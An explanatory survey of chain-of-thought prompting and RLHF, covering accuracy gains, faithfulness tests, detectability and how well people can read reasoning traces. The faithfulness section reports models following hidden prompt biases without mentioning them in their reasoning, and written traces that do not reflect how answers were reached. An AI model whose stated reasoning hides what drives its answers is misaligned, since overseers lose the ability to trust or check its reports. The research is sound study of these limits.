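# Chain-of-thought prompting and RLHF: what they do and do not change about the style of machine text

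## Quality, legibility, faithfulness and human-likeness of machine text

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Both took their best-known form in 2022, and people have credited both with making machine text more interpretable or more like human writing. Whether that is right depends on what "interpretable" and "like human writing" mean, and on how a model produces text.

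### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the product of the probabilities it assigns to successive tokens is high for the training text. To generate text, a program starts from a prompt (the input), picks a next token using the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats.

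In *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) compare the common rules for picking each token. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, which produces text with little variety. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens, which adds variety and some risk of incoherence. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p, so it has fewer tokens to choose from when the model strongly favours a few. Any measurement of a model's style therefore reflects both the model and the rule used to pick tokens.

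A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token on a large body of text. It continues the text it is given, which may not answer a question. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant-breeding treaties and a note on the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush and gives his dates in office in two sentences.

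All of that further training is called post-training. Lambert divides it into supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers; preference training, which includes RLHF and related methods and uses comparisons between answers; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for mathematics, code and other tasks whose results a program can check. Post-training changes the model's learned behaviour, but the model still generates text one token at a time, as Aalto University's *Instruction tuning and RLHF* notes about instruction fine-tuning.

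### The claims

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) made chain-of-thought prompting known with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote that a chain of thought provides "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model". They thought it suggests how the model might have reached an answer and gives people a chance to find where the reasoning went wrong. They added that how to fully explain the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

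AWS's *What is RLHF?*, an undated explainer from Amazon's cloud business, gives the popular version of the claim about RLHF. It presents RLHF as a technique for training systems "to appear more human", with raters scoring which responses sound more human. The explainer is good evidence that the claim circulates, but poor evidence that it is true. The claim also fits poorly with the research version in Lambert's account, where the training signal conveys what a better response looks like, since a better response need not be a more human one.

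In *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024) tested three versions of GPT-3 (original, instruction-tuned and RLHF-trained) on subject-verb agreement, the acceptability of sentences and knowledge of everyday events. The RLHF version came closest to the human participants, including in the errors it made. This is evidence about linguistic judgement rather than prose style, since a model could match people on all three tasks and still write paragraphs that no person would write.

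Another view, contrary to both claims, is that the two techniques mainly raise quality. Wu and colleagues state it most plainly, though they do not argue against anyone. Their survey lists RLHF and chain of thought among the sources of models' "strong generation capabilities". They say that RLHF makes output helpful and harmless, and that written-out steps help with complex problems. One result from Wei and colleagues fits this view. Several people wrote the example reasoning for the prompts, one of them in both a full and a terse version, and every set beat ordinary prompting by a wide margin. Wei and colleagues concluded that success "does not depend on a particular linguistic style".

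Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, but he objects to calling it "just style" because how an answer presents information is part of what makes it useful. Everyone in this dispute can therefore accept that RLHF changes style. They disagree about whether it moves text towards what people write or towards what people rate highly.

### What the words mean, and how researchers measure them

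Style is the way a text is written, which covers its word choice, grammar, length, layout and tone. Lambert uses the word more narrowly, for the manner of an answer, and calls the answer's structure its format. Quality, legibility, faithfulness and human-likeness each range from worse to better, or at least researchers treat them that way, whereas style does not.

**Quality** is how correct, useful or preferred an output is. For questions with known answers, researchers report accuracy, the share that the model gets right. For open-ended requests, which have no answer key, they report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the tested model's answer to one from a fixed reference model. At 50%, the judge prefers each model equally often. The judge is often a language model too. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*,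 used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions with a GPT-4-based judge in place of human raters.

**Legibility** is how well a reader can follow and check a text. It can be measured directly by asking readers to rate the text or by testing them, for example by planting an error and counting how many readers find it. Ratings and tests can disagree because a reader may find a smooth text clear and still miss the error in it.

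Studies with readers are slow, and much of the research on legibility uses substitutes. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found no agreed definition of legibility for reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Some researchers ask people whether a trace makes sense. Others ask an AI judge, or check how well a weak model can catch a strong model's bad answers. Roytburg and colleagues add their own measure, transfer utility. They give a weaker model the opening of a trace, check whether it can then solve the problem, and average the results over openings of increasing length. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, instead count constructions that psycholinguistic research associates with difficult reading, such as three or more nouns in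 a row and long gaps between grammatically related words. Their method scales well, but it predicts difficulty without testing readers.

**Faithfulness** is how accurately a reasoning trace shows what determined the answer. The standard treatment, Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), predates chain-of-thought prompting. It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its outputs.

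An explanation can help people and still be worthless as a record of how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness at all, because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also want researchers to describe faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and a critic who looks long enough will find a case where it fails.

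*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes four experiments that alter a model's written reasoning and check the effect on its answer. The experimenters cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake into it, reword it, or replace it with rows of dots. The paper's example is the question of what 5! equals. The original steps multiply 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 and reach 120. If someone changes that result to 100 and the model then answers 100, the answer depended on the written steps. If the model still answers 120, the steps appear not to have affected the answer.

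These edits test different things. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes removing steps, which tests whether a model needs its reasoning, from inserting errors, which tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what comes after. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews further methods. In one, researchers add a bias to the prompt, such as example questions whose correct answers follow a positional pattern, and check whether the reasoning mentions it; models followed such patterns without mentioning them. In another, researchers make the model unlearn a particular step and check whether its prediction changes. All of these tests are proxies, so a report that a trace is "faithful" means little unless it names the test used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also warns that results can vary across tasks and models.

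**Human-likeness** is how close a text is to what people write. Linguists measure it by counting features. In a study described in Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, language models prompted with extracts from various genres used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate. This gap is hard to interpret without knowing how much human texts differ among themselves. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore compares consecutive passages by the same person and uses the variation between them to scale the distance between machine and human text. Machine text that varied much less than human text would also be a poor imitation.

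Another approach is to test whether people or programs can tell machine text from human text. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) had annotators rewrite prompts to remove the giveaways they had noticed, and took a fall in human detection accuracy as a sign that the gap had narrowed. A detector is a program that makes the same judgment by scoring each text, with higher scores for texts more likely to come from a machine.

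The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one. Suppose a detector gives three machine texts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human texts the scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The machine text at 0.9 scores higher than all three human texts, and those at 0.7 and 0.4 each score higher than two. The machine text therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

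An AUROC of 0.78 does not mean that the detector labels 78% of texts correctly. Labelling requires a cut-off, and at 0.5 this detector would correctly label two of the three machine texts and mislabel one human text as machine-written. When AUROC is used to measure human-likeness, a value closer to 0.5 means that the machine text is harder for that particular detector to distinguish from human text, though a better detector might still separate the two easily.

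### How the properties come apart

The following example shows that a text can have one of these properties without having another. The question is, "Pens cost £2 for three. How much do 12 pens cost?" The correct answer is £8. The answers and test results below are invented.

| Answer | What a test finds | Strong on | Weak on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Twelve pens make four sets of three. Four sets at £2 each cost £8." | The prompt contained a note with the answer £8. When the note gives £9, the model answers £9. | Quality, legibility | Faithfulness |
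| "12/3:q=4. 2q. 8." | When an experimenter changes q to 5, the model answers 10. | Quality, faithfulness | Legibility |
| "One pen costs about 70p, so 12 pens cost £8.40." | Readers quickly find the mistake, which is rounding too early. | Legibility | Quality |
| "dunno, 8 or 9 quid? they had a deal on last week" | Readers take it for a text message from a friend. | Human-likeness | Quality |

A model that actually divided 12 by 3 could have written exactly the same answer about four sets of three, so a reader can't tell from the text whether the model did the division.

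Roytburg and colleagues compared 12 reasoning models and found that the traces of more accurate models tended to be less useful to a weaker model. Accuracy and this usefulness, called transfer utility, had a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first on accuracy but eleventh on transfer utility. The tendency is loose, since Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third on accuracy and first on transfer utility. What helps a small language model also may not help a person.

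Clark and colleagues studied features that matter to human readers. All nine of the frontier and near-frontier models they tested used rare word sequences more often than people do, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally take living ones. Older and smaller Llama models were among the closest to student essays on several of these measures. But more capable models do not seem bound to write this way. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficulty-linked features, although only eight of the differences had 95% intervals that did not overlap.

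For quality and human-likeness, the most direct comparison is by Xu and Zubiaga. They expected that RLHF might blur the line between human and machine text. On an instruction-following task, three versions of Llama-7B gave these results:

| Version | Win rate (%) | AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT | AUROC, GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.14 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.44 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
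| RLHF | 20.62 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Quality and detectability rose together at each stage. Part of the rise in detectability probably comes from length, since the trained models wrote longer answers and both detectors do better on longer texts. The human texts were also poorly matched to the machine texts, because they were expert answers to biomedical questions while the models were responding to general instructions. This mismatch applies to all three versions, so it cannot easily explain the upward trend, but it makes the individual AUROC values hard to interpret. The pattern did not repeat on a second task, answering questions from the Stack Exchange forums. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.91 for the base model to 0.84 after RLHF, while GPTZero's rose from 0.71 to 0.82 with fine-tuning and dropped back to 0.72 after RLHF. The RLHF version's answers also overlapped least with the human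 reference answers, so quality did not clearly improve on this task either.

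## How chain-of-thought prompting works and where it improves answers

Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the prompt, not the model's parameters, so any improvement has to come from the prompt and the text the model then generates.

### Worked examples and a single sentence

Wei and colleagues' method builds on few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples before the new question. An ordinary example consists of a question and its answer, and Wei and colleagues put a worked solution between the two. In one of their examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The new question concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. After the chain-of-thought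 prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" used the same eight handwritten examples for almost all of its arithmetic tests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. On problems that need only one step, accuracy rose little or fell. The benefit appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with the ordinary prompt.

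Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much of the same benefit without any examples. They prompted the model twice. The first prompt was the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model continued with its reasoning. The second prompt repeated all of this and added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems. Prompts with eight worked examples still did better, at 48.7% on GSM8K and 93.0% on MultiArith.

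The exact sentence mattered a good deal. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 of them on MultiArith, including these:

| Sentence placed before the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7 |
| "Let's think about this logically." | 74.5 |
| "Let's think" | 57.5 |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7 |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8 |
| None | 17.7 |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | 17.5 |

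### Sampling several chains and taking a vote

A model that samples its tokens can write many different traces for the same question. Let q be the question, r a reasoning trace and a an answer. If the model writes a trace before answering, the probability that it gives a particular answer is a sum over every trace it might write:

$$p(a\mid q)=\sum_{r}p(r\mid q)\,p(a\mid q,r)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes trace r. The second is the probability that it gives answer a after writing r, which is usually close to 1 when a is the answer r leads to.

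In an invented problem, a baker makes 5 trays of 12 rolls, sells 38 and gives away 6, and the question is how many are left. This example assumes that a model could write only the following five chains.

| Chain | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 38 = 22. | 0.30 | 22 |
| 5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 38 = 22. 22 − 6 = 16. | 0.20 | 16 |
| 38 + 6 = 44. 5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 44 = 16. | 0.20 | 16 |
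| 5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 6 = 54. 54 − 38 = 16. | 0.15 | 16 |
| 5 × 12 = 60. 60 − 38 = 32. 32 − 6 = 26. | 0.15 | 26 |

Greedy search produces the chain at the top of the table, which leaves out the rolls the baker gave away and gives the wrong answer, 22. But the three chains that reach 16 have a combined probability of 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.55, so 16 is the most probable answer even though the most probable chain is wrong.

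A real model can write too many chains to add up, so Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, estimated the sum by sampling. They drew 40 chains for each question and took the most common final answer. For the baker's rolls, 40 samples would give about 22 votes for 16, 12 votes for 22 and 6 votes for 26. On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability of its chain, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%, which was no better than a plain count.

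Voting relies on correct chains reaching the same answer more often than wrong ones do. It did little for UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model that got 4.1% of GSM8K right with a single chain and 7.3% with the vote. It also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. A majority vote over 40 essays would require some way of deciding which essays agree.

### Why extra text helps

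One explanation is that writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more calculations in sequence. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many calculations can build on one another within a single pass. Once the model writes an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, and the next pass can start from it.

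In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a chain of thought extends what transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve. Without one, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input grows. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, provided that its internal vectors grow slightly with input length.

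They also trained small transformers on tasks that seem to require working in sequence. One was to combine a series of permutations, which is like following cups as someone shuffles them. Another was to square a number repeatedly. The models needed only a few layers with a chain, but without one they needed a great many or failed. A single layer was enough to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, which a network can do in parallel.

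*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, a complexity class slightly larger than AC⁰. With a chain of unlimited length, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. These theorems cover what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters, but they don't establish whether training finds such a setting.

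Another explanation concerns the training data. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, use the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" as an example. Wikipedia's pages on countries name their capitals, and its pages on cities describe their climates, but a page about France is unlikely to describe the climate of Paris. A model trained on these pages has rarely seen the two ends of the question together. If it first writes that the capital of France is Paris, it can use two associations that it has seen often. With A for the known fact, C for the wanted fact and B for the link between them, the calculation is

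$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_{B}P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A)$$

which holds when A has no further bearing on C once B is known. It is the formula for traces again, with the linking fact as the trace.

Prystawski and colleagues proved, for a simplified case, that reasoning through intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate than estimating the answer directly. A model that has never seen two variables together has no examples of their relationship to learn from, and in practice it tends to guess based on how common each outcome is overall. They then trained transformers on artificial worlds of 100 linked variables, showing only some of the variables in each training sample. Reasoning through intermediate variables improved the models' estimates only when the samples consisted of variables close to one another in the network. Models that chose their own intermediate variables did about as well as models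 that were given the ideal ones. Training on local samples and reasoning through intermediate variables also took much less data than training on all the variables at once.

### Experiments with invalid, empty and irrelevant steps

A model needs text that names the link between two facts in order to connect them, but for serial computation it needs only tokens that carry intermediate results forward, even if readers can't understand them. Several groups have investigated how much the readable meaning of the steps contributes.

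Wei and colleagues tested three altered prompts. In one, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as the ordinary prompt, so extra tokens alone were not enough to improve the answers of 2022 models, and neither was recalling relevant knowledge too late to use it. In the third, the model wrote only an equation before the answer. This helped on problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K, where much of the difficulty is turning the story into an equation.

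Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested worked examples with invalid reasoning. One problem gives Leah 32 chocolates and her sister 42, and asks how many remain after they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42. The invalid one subtracts them and introduces an unexplained 6, but still ends with the correct answer, 39. With text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, accuracy was 15.4% without worked solutions, 48.5% with valid ones and 39.5% with invalid ones, so the invalid examples produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from valid ones. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports a similar pattern on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult and varied tasks, where invalid examples worked almost as well as valid ones and better than examples that gave only answers.

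When Wang and colleagues' model reached the right answer, the steps it wrote were almost always valid, even though the reasoning in its examples was invalid. The model could already solve such problems, and the examples mostly showed it what kind of text to produce. The worked solutions still had to relate to their questions, however. When they used unrelated numbers and wording, accuracy fell to 11.0%, below the score with no worked solutions. Shuffling the order of the steps reduced accuracy to 23.1%.

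Filler tokens, such as dots, test whether extra tokens help a model even when they contain no reasoning. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it cannot pass an intermediate result back in as new input. Dots do, however, give the network more positions at which to work in parallel. Early results were poor, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that small transformers could learn to use filler, though only with training designed for the task.

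Filler has since improved the accuracy of some larger models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) inserted dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. For questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", this filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, it nearly doubled the scores of DeepSeek V3, to 61.0%, and Kimi K2, to 36.4%. Neither model had received special training with filler, although the prompts included five examples that contained it. But DeepSeek V3 gained only three points when it had to recall two facts and add them, Qwen 3 480B gained nothing on addition, and filler placed before the question did not help on any of the tasks.

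**Corrupted traces.** The strongest evidence against a need for readable meaning comes from models trained on the wrong traces. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the cells that a standard search algorithm had examined, and a correct path. In a corrupted version of the data, every maze came with the search record of some other maze. On new mazes of the same type, the models gave these results:

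| Training data | Correct paths (%) | Valid traces among correct paths (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes and paths only | 10.0 | no traces |
| With the matching search record | 79.9 | 97.7 |
| With another maze's search record | 83.3 | 0.0 |

The model trained on mismatched records never wrote a valid trace but still found slightly more paths. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the records, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They suggest that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, saw something similar when they fine-tuned small language models on reading-comprehension questions. For a question about where a man had worked while he held a university job, the model's trace cited an irrelevant post at a Royal Air Force college, but the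 model still named the correct museum.

A maze solver with a vocabulary of 944 tokens differs greatly from a large model trained on much of the internet. In ordinary use, a large model's steps usually do contain relevant calculations. Wei and colleagues checked 50 correct GSM8K answers by hand and found sound reasoning in 48, though sound reasoning need not be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. The corrupted-trace experiments show only that a gain in accuracy is not, by itself, evidence that the steps mean what they appear to mean.

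### Where the gains lie

If written steps help mainly by carrying a calculation forward, they should help most with problems that involve calculation. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, found this pattern in 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (for example, sorting words or tracking a coin through a series of flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1% without it.

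In their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, Sprague and colleagues also found that chain-of-thought prompting gave almost no gain on commonsense and reading-comprehension questions. It did improve results on MMLU, a broad exam covering many subjects, but as much as 95% of that gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

They also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. A model first wrote its plan as a short program or a set of logical statements. Then the model answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step, or an external program ran it. Working through the plan accounted for most of the gain, and the external program usually did better still. This fits the account based on serial computation.

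The evidence that chain-of-thought prompting helps large models link facts is more mixed. In Wang, Min and colleagues' experiments, worked solutions more than doubled the score on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require joining two facts. Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain on MuSiQue, whose questions also require joining several facts. One reason may be that newer models join facts without being told to, whether or not they write out the steps.

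That possibility complicates every such figure, because a gain is accuracy with a chain minus accuracy without one, and many models write a chain even when they aren't asked to. Sprague and colleagues checked that the answer came early in the models' direct responses, but most researchers have done less. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) looked at 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning in the supposedly direct answer.

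Ariel and colleagues measured direct answers in two ways. They either asked the model for the final answer without working, or wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 more tokens. When they asked 29 open-weight models for only the final answer on GSM8K, 43% of the answers ran past 16 tokens, and most of those contained reasoning. When the prompt did not mention working at all, almost every answer ran past 16 tokens.

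The difference was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model that they ran with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, chain-of-thought prompting gained 16.0 points over the answers they had cut short by starting the model's reply, but only 2.7 over the answers they had requested without reasoning. Written reasoning still helped this model a lot. The instruction added little because the model had already written reasoning for most of the questions, even when asked not to. Starting a model's reply can itself disturb the answer, so the 16.0 points may not all come from reasoning. In about one in five pairs of models, the choice of comparison also changed which model gained more. Flagship models from three leading developers now reason by default and offer no way to turn it off, so the instruction adds even less.

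An instruction to reason can also make answers worse. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, reports that at one level of difficulty the instruction raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. At the hardest level, the answers had to be in JSON, a strict data format. With the reasoning prompt, 11 of 13 models produced valid JSON less often, and Mistral-7B's share of valid output fell from 70.4% to 7.3%, probably because the reasoning used up space that the formatted answer needed.

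### What the prompt changes in the visible text

The most obvious effect of chain-of-thought prompting is longer replies. Ariel and colleagues print one model's replies to a single question about dividing 10 by a fraction. The reply they cut short has 12 tokens, the reply to a request for only the answer has 84, and the reply to "Let's think step by step" has 218.

The other change is in format, which follows what the prompt shows. When Ariel and colleagues put five questions with bare answers before the real one, the share of long replies on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Kojima and colleagues used worked examples from a commonsense quiz to prompt a model on mathematics. On a mathematics test that was multiple-choice, like the quiz, these examples raised accuracy from 22.4% to 31.9%. On MultiArith, where the answers are plain numbers, accuracy was only 27.0% with these examples, against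 88.2% with examples of the right kind. Different instructions also led the model to set out its reasoning in quite different ways.

The examples can therefore change the wording of the output in almost any way. Wei and colleagues' usual solutions give each action its own short sentence, as a school textbook might, while their terse version puts a multiplication and its meaning in the same sentence. Someone who wanted chatty reasoning could write chatty examples. But the method does not select for prose that sounds human. Prompting involves no score for style, and self-consistency counts only final answers, so a clumsy chain that ends in 16 gets the same vote as an elegant one.

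## What written-out reasoning tells a reader

When Wei and colleagues call a model's written steps an "interpretable window," they claim both that people can follow the steps (legibility) and that the steps show what produced the answer (faithfulness).

### How well people follow traces

Text that is good for training a model can be tiring for a person to read. Bhambri and colleagues recruited 100 people and gave each group of 25 a different kind of trace. Everyone saw the same five questions about events that overlap in time, together with the model's answers. One group read raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Two groups read versions that GPT-4o-mini had written from those traces, either as short summaries or as explanations. The last group read very short traces in which a program had named the type of question and the relevant fact. Participants rated how well they could follow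 and anticipate the reasoning, whether it seemed complete, and how demanding it was to read. Their average ratings, out of 5, were:

| Type of trace | Interpretability (higher is better) | Cognitive load (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw DeepSeek-R1 trace | 3.39 | 4.59 |
| Summary of the trace | 4.48 | 2.43 |
| Explanation of the trace | 4.28 | 2.50 |
| Program-written trace | 4.77 | 2.53 |

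Bhambri and colleagues also fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on each kind of trace. The raw DeepSeek-R1 traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models. The program-written traces, which readers found the clearest, gave the lowest. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the ratings of these two kinds of trace differed significantly on every measure.

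A score of 3.39 is still above the middle of the scale, so people found the raw traces difficult but not incomprehensible. These scores are only ratings, so they don't show whether a trace helps people get anything right.

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues had 559 people each solve ten reasoning problems like those in the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. One group saw only a model's answer, another saw its full reasoning trace before the answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace beside the answer. The summaries made people trust and enjoy the model more, but their scores were no better than with the answer alone. Full traces from an open-weight model with wordy reasoning made scores worse. All three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done. The statistical analysis linked traces to overestimation through people's enjoyment of the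 system, not through their trust in it.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for presenting solutions in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, and readers did well at finding mistakes in plain step-by-step text. The researchers had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and fact-linking questions in every format, and kept only the 27 questions that it got right in all six. They then planted a single error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions. Each of the 50 participants judged one question in all six formats, some with an error and some without.

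| Format | Preferred overall (%) | False alarms on correct text (%) | Planted errors located (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 | 7.7 | 95.5 |
| Subproblems solved in order | 22 | 20.8 | 90.5 |
| Most common answer's chain, with an agreement score | 0 | 12.5 | 73.2 |
| Direct answer | 6 | 12.5 | 60.0 |
| Plan followed by solution | 26 | 19.2 | 57.1 |
| General template followed by solution | 14 | 17.4 | 52.2 |

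The most popular format, a plan followed by its solution, was among the worst for locating errors. Participants most often said that the subproblem format made errors easiest to locate. It ranked second for locating errors, but it also produced the most false alarms.

These percentages are rough. Each comes from at most 50 judgements, divided between correct and faulty text, so one or two people can move a figure by several points. Lim and colleagues also planted errors in the fact-linking questions for only two of the formats, so the errors differed somewhat between formats. Readers located far fewer errors in the format with an agreement score than in plain step-by-step text, although it is the same kind of text with a note of how many sampled chains reached the same answer. The note may have reassured them, or the difference may be due to chance.

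The good result for plain steps is compatible with the poor ratings for DeepSeek-R1's traces because the texts differ greatly in length. The solutions that Lim and colleagues used averaged about four steps. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of more than 15,000 tokens on mathematical questions for a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. A reader can check four steps one by one, but few people would do that with a text the length of a long magazine article.

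People's trust also responds to how confident the reasoning sounds. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people checked factual claims with a model's help. They trusted the model more and followed its advice more often when its reasoning was correct. But adding expressions of certainty also increased trust, and adding expressions of uncertainty reduced it. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

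A smaller study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), had a more favourable result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how trustworthy something was, with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. With the explanations, accuracy rose by 29% and confidence by 25%. But the explanations justified the model's own conclusions, so part of the gain may have come from people adopting a correct conclusion without checking the reasoning.

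### Whether a better display helps

If long blocks of text are the problem, presenting the same reasoning differently might solve it. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 125 students. Each student judged whether each of ten solutions to school mathematics problems was correct and identified the faulty step if there was one. One group read ordinary text. The others used interactive displays that showed the problem and its key numbers beside the solution, with each quantity in its own colour. The three displays presented the solution as highlighted text, simplified program code, or a diagram with quantities as nodes and operations as arrows.

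| Display | Correct verdicts (%) | Faulty step located (%) | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Program code | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays did significantly better than ordinary text on both accuracy measures. The differences among them were not significant for verdicts, nor were the differences in time.

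The verdict scores have a serious weakness because nine of every ten solutions contained an error. A student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. Locating the faulty step is a better test because students can't score well just by marking everything wrong, and the diagram's advantage was larger there, at 19 percentage points. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, which were the main weakness of the popular formats in Lim and colleagues' study. The solutions were also short, at four to seven steps.

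Felder and colleagues worked with traces from DeepSeek-R1. Their system, ReTrace, uses a second model to divide a trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it, and to summarize each phase. Readers see the summaries first and can open any part to read the original text. The system has two layouts, nested blocks and a timeline.

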